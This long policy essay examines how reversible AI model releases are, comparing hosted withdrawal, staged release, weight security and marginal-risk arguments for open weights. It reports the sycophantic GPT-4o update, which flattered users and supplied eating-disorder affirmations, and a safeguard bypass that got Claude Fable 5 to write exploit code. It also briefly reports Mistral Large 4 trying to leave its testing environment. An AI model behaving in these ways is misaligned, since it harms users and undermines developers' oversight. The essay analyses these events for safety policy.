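OpenAI used the same High threshold for gpt-oss as for its hosted models, but in practice the standard was stricter for open weights. OpenAI applied the threshold to a maliciously altered version of gpt-oss. It also treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology and still released it in July 2025, with safeguards around the model. Those safeguards would not have protected published weights, so a High rating for gpt-oss would presumably have kept its weights private.

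OpenAI may have been more lenient in one respect. Wallace and colleagues say they emphasized what gpt-oss added beyond existing models more than they had in earlier releases, because OpenAI could do so little after publication. They warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

Z.AI has gone further on paper by endorsing lower thresholds for open weights in its framework with Concordia AI, but the framework gives no number, so it is hard to tell whether a developer has complied. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, acknowledges that "release is irreversible". The company promises robust safety tests, staged releases and support for defenders, and it plans to research whether a model can be generally intelligent without having dangerous abilities. A developer could do all of this and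 still accept as much risk from an open model as from a hosted one.

Thinking Machines Lab had published the weights of its first open-weight model, Inkling, about two weeks earlier. In *Inkling*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) found its model card much shorter than he expected from US AI companies. A short model card gives outsiders less to check, though it doesn't mean the company tested Inkling poorly. The company was still testing a smaller version, Inkling-Small, and said it would hold back those weights until it had finished.

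## Hosting a model first and guarding its weights

A developer that isn't ready to publish a model's weights can let people use the model over the internet and withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, both with models that the general public could use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version, finishing the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users to please them. It also fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

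According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday that it had a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The faulty version was in use for about five days. The median time from a drug's first reported adverse reaction to its first withdrawal was six years across the 462 drugs in the record of withdrawals, including those launched before 1960. The reversal was also more complete than a drug recall, because users had no copy of the update to keep using.

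OpenAI had tested the update before launch, partly by giving it to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it liked it, but that was weak evidence of safety, since people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had made the problem worse by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the other results were good.

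### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models. The order was a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, though the headline attributes the request to the White House. The department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to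 check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the next attempt produced an error, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. In a drug recall, the FDA's medical committee normally has two working days just to judge the hazard.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government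 published no evaluation that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. 9to5Mac reports that Lutnick dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Every user got the new classifier at once, which can't happen with an open-weight model.

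Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow bypass was a poor reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that nobody outside the government knew what the standard was. It considered the episode in some ways worse than FDA review, because the government gave no public reasons and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its model back.

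A government can reasonably suspend a hosted model on weak evidence, because if the suspension is a mistake, users lose access for some weeks and the developer can then restore the service. But somebody has to review the evidence soon afterwards. US drug law requires an expedited hearing after an emergency suspension, but Anthropic had no comparable procedure to rely on.

### What a withdrawal costs and what it cannot undo

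The suspension disrupted some users' work even though Fable 5 had been available for only three days. A writer at ServeTheHome, a website about computer servers, had to stop a development project because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at it. A suspension after a year would probably have done more harm, because more companies would have built products on the model. For at least two weeks, Mythos 5 users also went without a tool for defending software.

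Switching off a model doesn't undo what people did with its answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that while the GPT-4o update was live, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. A person who really was ill could have received the same encouragement, and restoring the older model would not have helped someone who had already acted on it. Code for a cyberattack also keeps working after the model that wrote it goes offline.

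A company that hosts a model can investigate what happened while people were using it. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. After a withdrawal, a company with such records could look for dangerous answers the model had already given and warn the people affected. A drug company usually has no list of its patients, and the developer of an open-weight model has no record of the model's answers. Keeping these records means that users have to give up some privacy.

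### Widening access in steps

Staged release uses this power to withdraw a model while the developer gathers evidence about it. The developer starts with a few people it trusts and decides at each step whether to admit more. A full sequence might look like this:

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | How it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | Obvious faults, and what the model can do without safeguards | Shut the model down |
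| Vetted testers | Outside specialists and government evaluators | Dangerous abilities that employees may not know how to find | Close the testers' accounts |
| Hosted access | Customers or the public | How people try to misuse the model, and faults in ordinary use | Switch it off or restore an older version |
| Controlled download | A few organizations under contract | How it performs on other people's machines and after fine-tuning | Require the holders to delete it, and rely on them to comply |
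| Public weights | Anyone | Whatever users choose to report | Stop further downloads from its own page |

The developer should decide before each step what evidence would stop it from going further. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open up a model in proportion to how safe they can show it to be. One method they cite is the "safety case" developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a developer makes precise claims about safety and supports each with evidence and argument.

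A developer loses most of its power to stop a model's use at the fourth step, controlled download. Meta gave its LLaMA weights only to researchers it had approved, and they leaked within about a week. A developer should therefore probably have nearly as much evidence of safety before a controlled download as before publication, unless the recipients are few and have good security.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. In February it published only a much smaller version, warning that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI. In *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019), OpenAI reported that people found the full model's text only slightly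 more convincing than that of the next largest version, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI couldn't reverse any of these steps, because it published weights each time. It used small models to learn about a larger one, which works only if the danger grows gradually with size. The delay also didn't keep a similar model out of public hands. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of rented computing.

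### Mistral Large 4

On October 6, 2026, the French company Mistral first offered a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights, as a hosted service. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral monitored its use and automatically blocked malicious requests, particularly for hacking. Leading security companies and government authorities got separate access to test the model's hacking abilities more thoroughly. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that their version had fewer safety restrictions.

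Mistral planned to publish the weights on October 27 and did so two days late, 23 days after the preview began.

The delay in releasing the weights served some safety purpose. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, and Mistral says it adjusted the model's safeguards because the model could make real attacks easier. But Mistral also had commercial reasons to wait. It was still training the model and expected large improvements within weeks. It offered the preview at half price for the first two weeks, which would have helped attract customers. When it released the weights, Mistral said that testing with governments and corporate users had helped improve the model's performance, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

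The schedule suggests that business mattered more. Mistral named a publication date before the outside testers had finished, and it doesn't seem to have announced what result would have made it cancel. The published version was also an upgrade of the preview version, so unless Mistral repeated the tests on the final weights, some of its evidence came from a different model.

Mistral regards the loss of control as partly an advantage. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Journal du Net that publication guarantees nobody can cut off customers' access, since copies will exist all over the internet. Many businesses would find that persuasive after the Fable 5 suspension, but nobody could cut off attackers' access either. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports the company's own figure that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but this describes the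 model before anyone has altered it.

### What hosted use can and cannot show

A hosted trial is best at revealing how people behave. The developer can count how many users ask for help with an attack, see which tricks they try, and find problems that nobody thought to look for. Even blocked requests show what people would do with an unprotected copy.

The hosted trial gives much less evidence about what an unprotected copy could do. In Mistral's public preview, the company's filters stopped malicious requests, so a lack of successful attacks would mostly show that the filters worked, and an attacker with the weights could run the model without them. Mistral's less restricted version for security specialists gave better evidence, but unlike OpenAI's researchers with gpt-oss, the specialists may not have tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. A developer therefore needs both a hosted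 trial and a worst-case test.

Rare harms also take time to appear. Suppose 100,000 people use a hosted model for three weeks and none of them does serious harm with it. By the rule of three, as many as 3 in 100,000 users might still cause serious harm in a typical three-week period. If a million people then used the published model for two years, that rate would produce about 1,000 cases of serious harm. The real uncertainty is larger, since someone who starts planning an attack during the trial may not carry it out until months later.

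Developers could run longer trials, but competition discourages this. Mistral itself reported that open Chinese models already scored higher than Mistral Large 4 on a widely used index of general ability, so each week of delay risked making its model less attractive. A company further ahead of its rivals has more time for trials. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. They also note that OpenAI postponed its own open-weight release in 2025, citing safety concerns.

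Waiting to release a model's weights has fewer drawbacks if the developer hosts the model in the meantime than if it keeps the model in the laboratory. Customers already benefit from the model and pay for it, and the developer learns more about the model before releasing weights it cannot take back. However, a hosted preview is a poor substitute for a business that needs to run the model on its own computers.

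### Keeping the weights from being stolen

These steps depend on the developer having the only copies of the weights. If somebody steals the weights during the first step, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, and it won't yet have gathered most of the evidence. Drug companies face a milder version of this problem, because a stolen box of an experimental drug is dangerous to the people who take it, but the thief can't make more from the box alone. Under US rules, a company testing an unapproved drug can supply it only to approved investigators, must record each shipment, and must generally get unused supplies back.

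In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, describe 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribing employees and exploiting unknown software flaws. They define five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker a developer could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
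| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or malicious insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels measure protection against theft and don't depend on how dangerous the model is, so a developer has to decide which level its model needs. A model useful mainly for petty fraud might be safe enough at level 2 or 3, while a state might spend heavily to steal one that can find unknown flaws in an enemy's software.

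Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. They also advise developers to hire outside experts to try to steal the weights, and to use hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running.

The large size of the model file also gives security staff time to notice a theft if the company limits how fast data can leave its secure computers. Copying a 500-gigabyte model over the network would take more than four and a half days at 10 megabits per second, compared with just over an hour at 1,000 megabits per second. A low limit is harder to set for a busy service that sends a lot of text to its users, and it doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

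In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits of this kind, along with a rule that two people must approve access to its weights. It aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That protection corresponds roughly to level 3, although Anthropic uses its own scale. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic or any other company had reached that level in 2026, because companies keep the details of their security secret, often for good reasons.

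Level 5 is probably still not achievable. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that it was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited this judgment and gave Level 5 as an example of a standard that a company couldn't meet alone.

Developers also have to guard against their own models. Stock said Large 4 had tried to get out of its testing environment, though Mistral expected this and prevented it. An AI agent working on a developer's internal computers may already have some of the access that an outside attacker would have to gain. An agent that can find and exploit software flaws might get more access, even if nobody asked it to.

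### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had done this through 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer could send that many in a few weeks, so it's possible that no single account looked suspicious. Outsiders can't examine the Anthropic records that would support the allegation.

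The developer can close such accounts, but it can't retrieve the answers already collected through them. If it later withdraws the original model because of a fault, a model trained on those answers may have learned the same fault. For example, a rival's model trained on answers from the GPT-4o update, collected during its five days in service, could have picked up its flattery.

Copying a model by training on its answers is slower and less complete than stealing its weights. The new model can learn only from the answers the original gives, so a filter that blocks instructions for a weapon also keeps them out of the rival's training data. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those that no customer was allowed to use.

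### How the risk of theft affects the decision to train

Theft turns a hosted release into an irreversible one, so it also lowers the highest acceptable probability of harm. We can add it to the earlier example, in which a model brings a benefit b in each of two periods, a harmful model also does damage d, and δ is the weight given to the second period. Let q be the probability that somebody steals the weights before the developer can withdraw a harmful model. Suppose for simplicity that a stolen model does as much good or harm as the hosted one did. The threshold is then

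(1 + δ)b / (d + δb + δq(d − b))

With b = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 17 percent if theft is impossible and 10 percent if it is certain. If the chance of theft is 25 percent, the threshold is about 15 percent. If a model is 15 percent likely to be harmful, hosting it stops being worthwhile once the chance of theft exceeds about 22 percent.

A developer that trains a model and decides against releasing it still has a file that someone could steal, a risk it would not face if it did not have the model at all. The developer therefore has to make part of the judgment before training, by estimating how dangerous the model might become and whether its own security could stop the people who would want to steal it. If tests later show that the model is too dangerous to keep, the developer can delete every copy it holds, but this removes the danger only if nobody has already taken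 one.

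## When a comparable model is already public

All of these precautions are based on the assumption that withholding a model keeps its abilities from the public. That stops being true once someone else has published an equally capable model. Anyone who wants to misuse those abilities can download the existing model, so a second release adds little danger. Withholding the second model prevents whatever good it would have done, and it doesn't help anyone regain control of the first.

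If two painkillers have the same fault, a drug regulator can stop both, so refusing the second is part of removing the danger. Nobody can withdraw an AI model once its weights are public, so refusing a second model with the same fault leaves the danger from the first in place.

### Marginal risk as a calculation

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. An assessor estimates it by subtraction:

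marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term is harder to estimate. Without the release, people would still have search engines, hosted models and existing open-weight models, and a rival might publish a similar model next month.

Suppose the chance of a serious cyberattack in the next year is 2.1 percent if a developer publishes a model. If criminals could do nearly as well with an existing open-weight model, the chance without the release might be 2 percent, so the marginal risk of the release would be 0.1 percentage points. If the best public model were much weaker, the chance without the release might be 0.5 percent, and the same release would add 1.6 points.

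Assessors can disagree about a model even when they agree on what it can do because, as Zhang notes, they often lack a shared baseline. One developer might compare its model with a search engine and another with the best Chinese model. Hosted models are especially hard to count as part of the baseline, because an attacker who uses one has to get past its filters and may lose the account.

The same subtraction applies to benefits. Suppose an existing model already does 90 percent of what the new one would do, for honest and malicious users alike. The release then adds only a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the damage. Because both shrink by the same proportion, their ratio, which is the release threshold for an irreversible decision, doesn't change. A comparable public model makes the decision less important, but it doesn't by itself justify publication.

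The case for publishing is stronger if the new model would help honest users more than attackers. In July 2026 some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to reports that Anthropic mentioned. Under such a ban, an equally capable American model would help law-abiding companies a lot but give almost no benefit to criminals who already had the Chinese one.

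### The NTIA's advice in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, based its July 2024 advice to President Biden on marginal risk. The agency gathered 332 public comments for its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions on open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions.

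The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Officials would support research and, if appropriate, require developers to undergo audits. They would track how long open models took to match closed ones, and could restrict access if the risks grew. The agency acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after somebody had released a model with a dangerous ability.

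Governments have since become much better at measuring what AI models can do. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was significantly weaker than the best closed US models. Governments have made less progress on acting on such results. Zhang finds that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict an open release, and the voluntary US review of new models apparently does not cover open weights.

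### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag that the NTIA wanted to track gives a developer with one of the best closed models a rough forecast of when an equal model will be public. Epoch AI estimates this lag from an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its list of dated findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a separate estimate for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

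| Source and date | Ability | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

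Open models may be further behind than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A reported lag of four months could therefore be nearly eight.

Which ability the assessor compares also matters. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, by Z.AI's own figures, the company's next model is slightly better than Claude Fable 5 at finding software flaws but worse at exploiting them. Price can matter as much as ability. AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on tasks that both solved every time. It paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and put the cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. A release that adds no new ability can still add risk if it makes attacks that much cheaper.

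### What a four-month delay is worth

Suppose a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months, and either model would be useful to attackers for the next two years. Refusing to publish prevents four of those 24 months of exposure, or one sixth.

The rival may change its mind, though. If it publishes with probability p and otherwise nobody does, refusal prevents on average

4p + 24(1 − p) months of exposure

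This is four months if the rival is certain to publish, but eight if the chance of that is 80 percent. More than half of those eight months come from the 20 percent chance that the rival holds back, so a developer that treats a likely release as certain can badly underestimate what its own refusal would achieve.

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and their future releases became less certain in October 2026. China's draft export rules would require a license for the weights of the most capable models and ban exports of AI with powerful hacking abilities, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that open-source exports would get streamlined licensing, so the rules might stop very few releases.

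The value of the delay also depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a public model causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders have prepared, which takes four months, and 2 units a month after that. It also brings 5 units of benefit a month.

| | Harm over two years | Benefit over two years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| Refuse, and defenders start only when the rival publishes | 72 | 100 | +28 |
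| Refuse, and defenders prepare during the four months | 40 | 100 | +60 |

The delay helps here only if defenders use it to prepare. To do that, they need access to the unpublished model or to a closed model that is about as capable. They could then search their own software for flaws, fix them, and make sure users install the fixes.

Z.AI tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14, 2026. It held back the weights until August 28 because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Z.AI says it worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 of these flaws were public when Z.AI announced the model, and that the company was still notifying the affected projects about many of the others. Two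 weeks was probably far too short for all the projects to write fixes and get them to users.

Even a finished fix can leave users exposed, because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. An attacker can work backward from the correction to the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser, producing working attacks for about $1,000 each. Software makers could use a delay to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

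Four months would help much less against a biological threat. Governments could improve disease monitoring a little, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

### The letter of July 2026 and two replies

More than 230 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. They acknowledge that a developer can't control weights once they are public, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix problems in a model they can examine. They also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas, in which case a country that restricted open models would lose the benefits and might still face the danger.

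Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips if many small companies run their own models, and that Meta's free models undercut its rivals.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so has the opposite interest, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never wanted a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because few attackers are legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

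Amodei disagrees with the letter about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon that would take years to defend against. The letter's case for defenders is mostly about software, where they can use the same model to find and fix flaws. It gives no similar reason for optimism about biology.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, sets a higher bar for intervention in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es). He says a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though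 he thought one eventually would.

Buytaert once called for something like an FDA for software. He now prefers to regulate AI like cars, with separate rules for manufacturers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol. Most harm from AI involves a product that somebody built and somebody else used, and rules for those people can prevent much of it. Those rules do less to stop an attacker who runs the weights at home, and Buytaert accepts that publication may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

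Buytaert's two questions are the right ones for calculating marginal risk, but his demand for clear evidence is harder to defend. US drug law puts the burden of proof on the company, while he puts it on the government. If the possible damage is very large, the release threshold may be well under 1 percent, and a government that waited for clear evidence could allow many releases that exceed it. Mandatory testing would partly solve this, because somebody would have to look for the evidence before publication.

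### A tool that nobody can switch off

Permanence is also one of the main reasons people want open weights. AISI lists among their benefits a dependable base that the provider can't change or discontinue. A hospital that has tested a model on its own records can keep using that exact version, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

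For smaller countries, the main worry is dependence on a foreign government. Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), a Turkish opinion column, cites the suspension of Fable 5 that June and argues that no country should rely solely on a service like it for defense, health care or finance. A ministry that held a copy of the weights could have kept working during the suspension.

This protection covers only the version a country already has. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans that relying uncritically on Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Beijing could, for example, use its draft export rules to withhold the next model. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, considers what those rules mean for countries that want control over their own AI.

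Permanence adds less to the case for publishing when a similar model is already available. A country that can download one good model gains some security from a second, especially if it comes from a different supplier, but it got most of the benefit from the first.

### Where the argument fails

Comparison with existing public models cannot justify the first release that crosses a dangerous level of capability. If no public model can help a novice make a biological weapon and the new one can, nearly all of the new model's risk is marginal risk. The existence of a closed model with the same ability is a weak justification, because its developer can still monitor and withdraw it.

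Small steps can also add up to a dangerous level, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they assessed gpt-oss. The Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 in December at 146.5, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 at 148.2 and Kimi K2.6 in April at 151.6. The largest step was 3.4 points, and the margins of error for neighboring models overlap, so each developer could have said, fairly accurately, that a similar model was already public. But the steps total 5.8 points, nearly three quarters of the average gap between open and closed models. The index measures general ability, not danger, but dangerous abilities could build up in the same way.

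Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do at the start of 2025. The comparison with today's models shows what withholding one model would achieve, and the fixed baseline shows how much the whole series of releases has added to what people can do.

Expected releases raise a different problem, because each developer can use another's to excuse its own. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and each is 90 percent sure that the other is about to publish. Each calculates that its own release adds only a tenth of the full risk, so both publish. If each had expected the other to wait, both might have kept their models private.

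A test that applied to both companies would remove the excuse. Amodei thinks such tests would have to apply worldwide, including in China, to work, and that Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Z.AI's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 is slight evidence that rivals can show restraint, though the delay lasted only two weeks. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.
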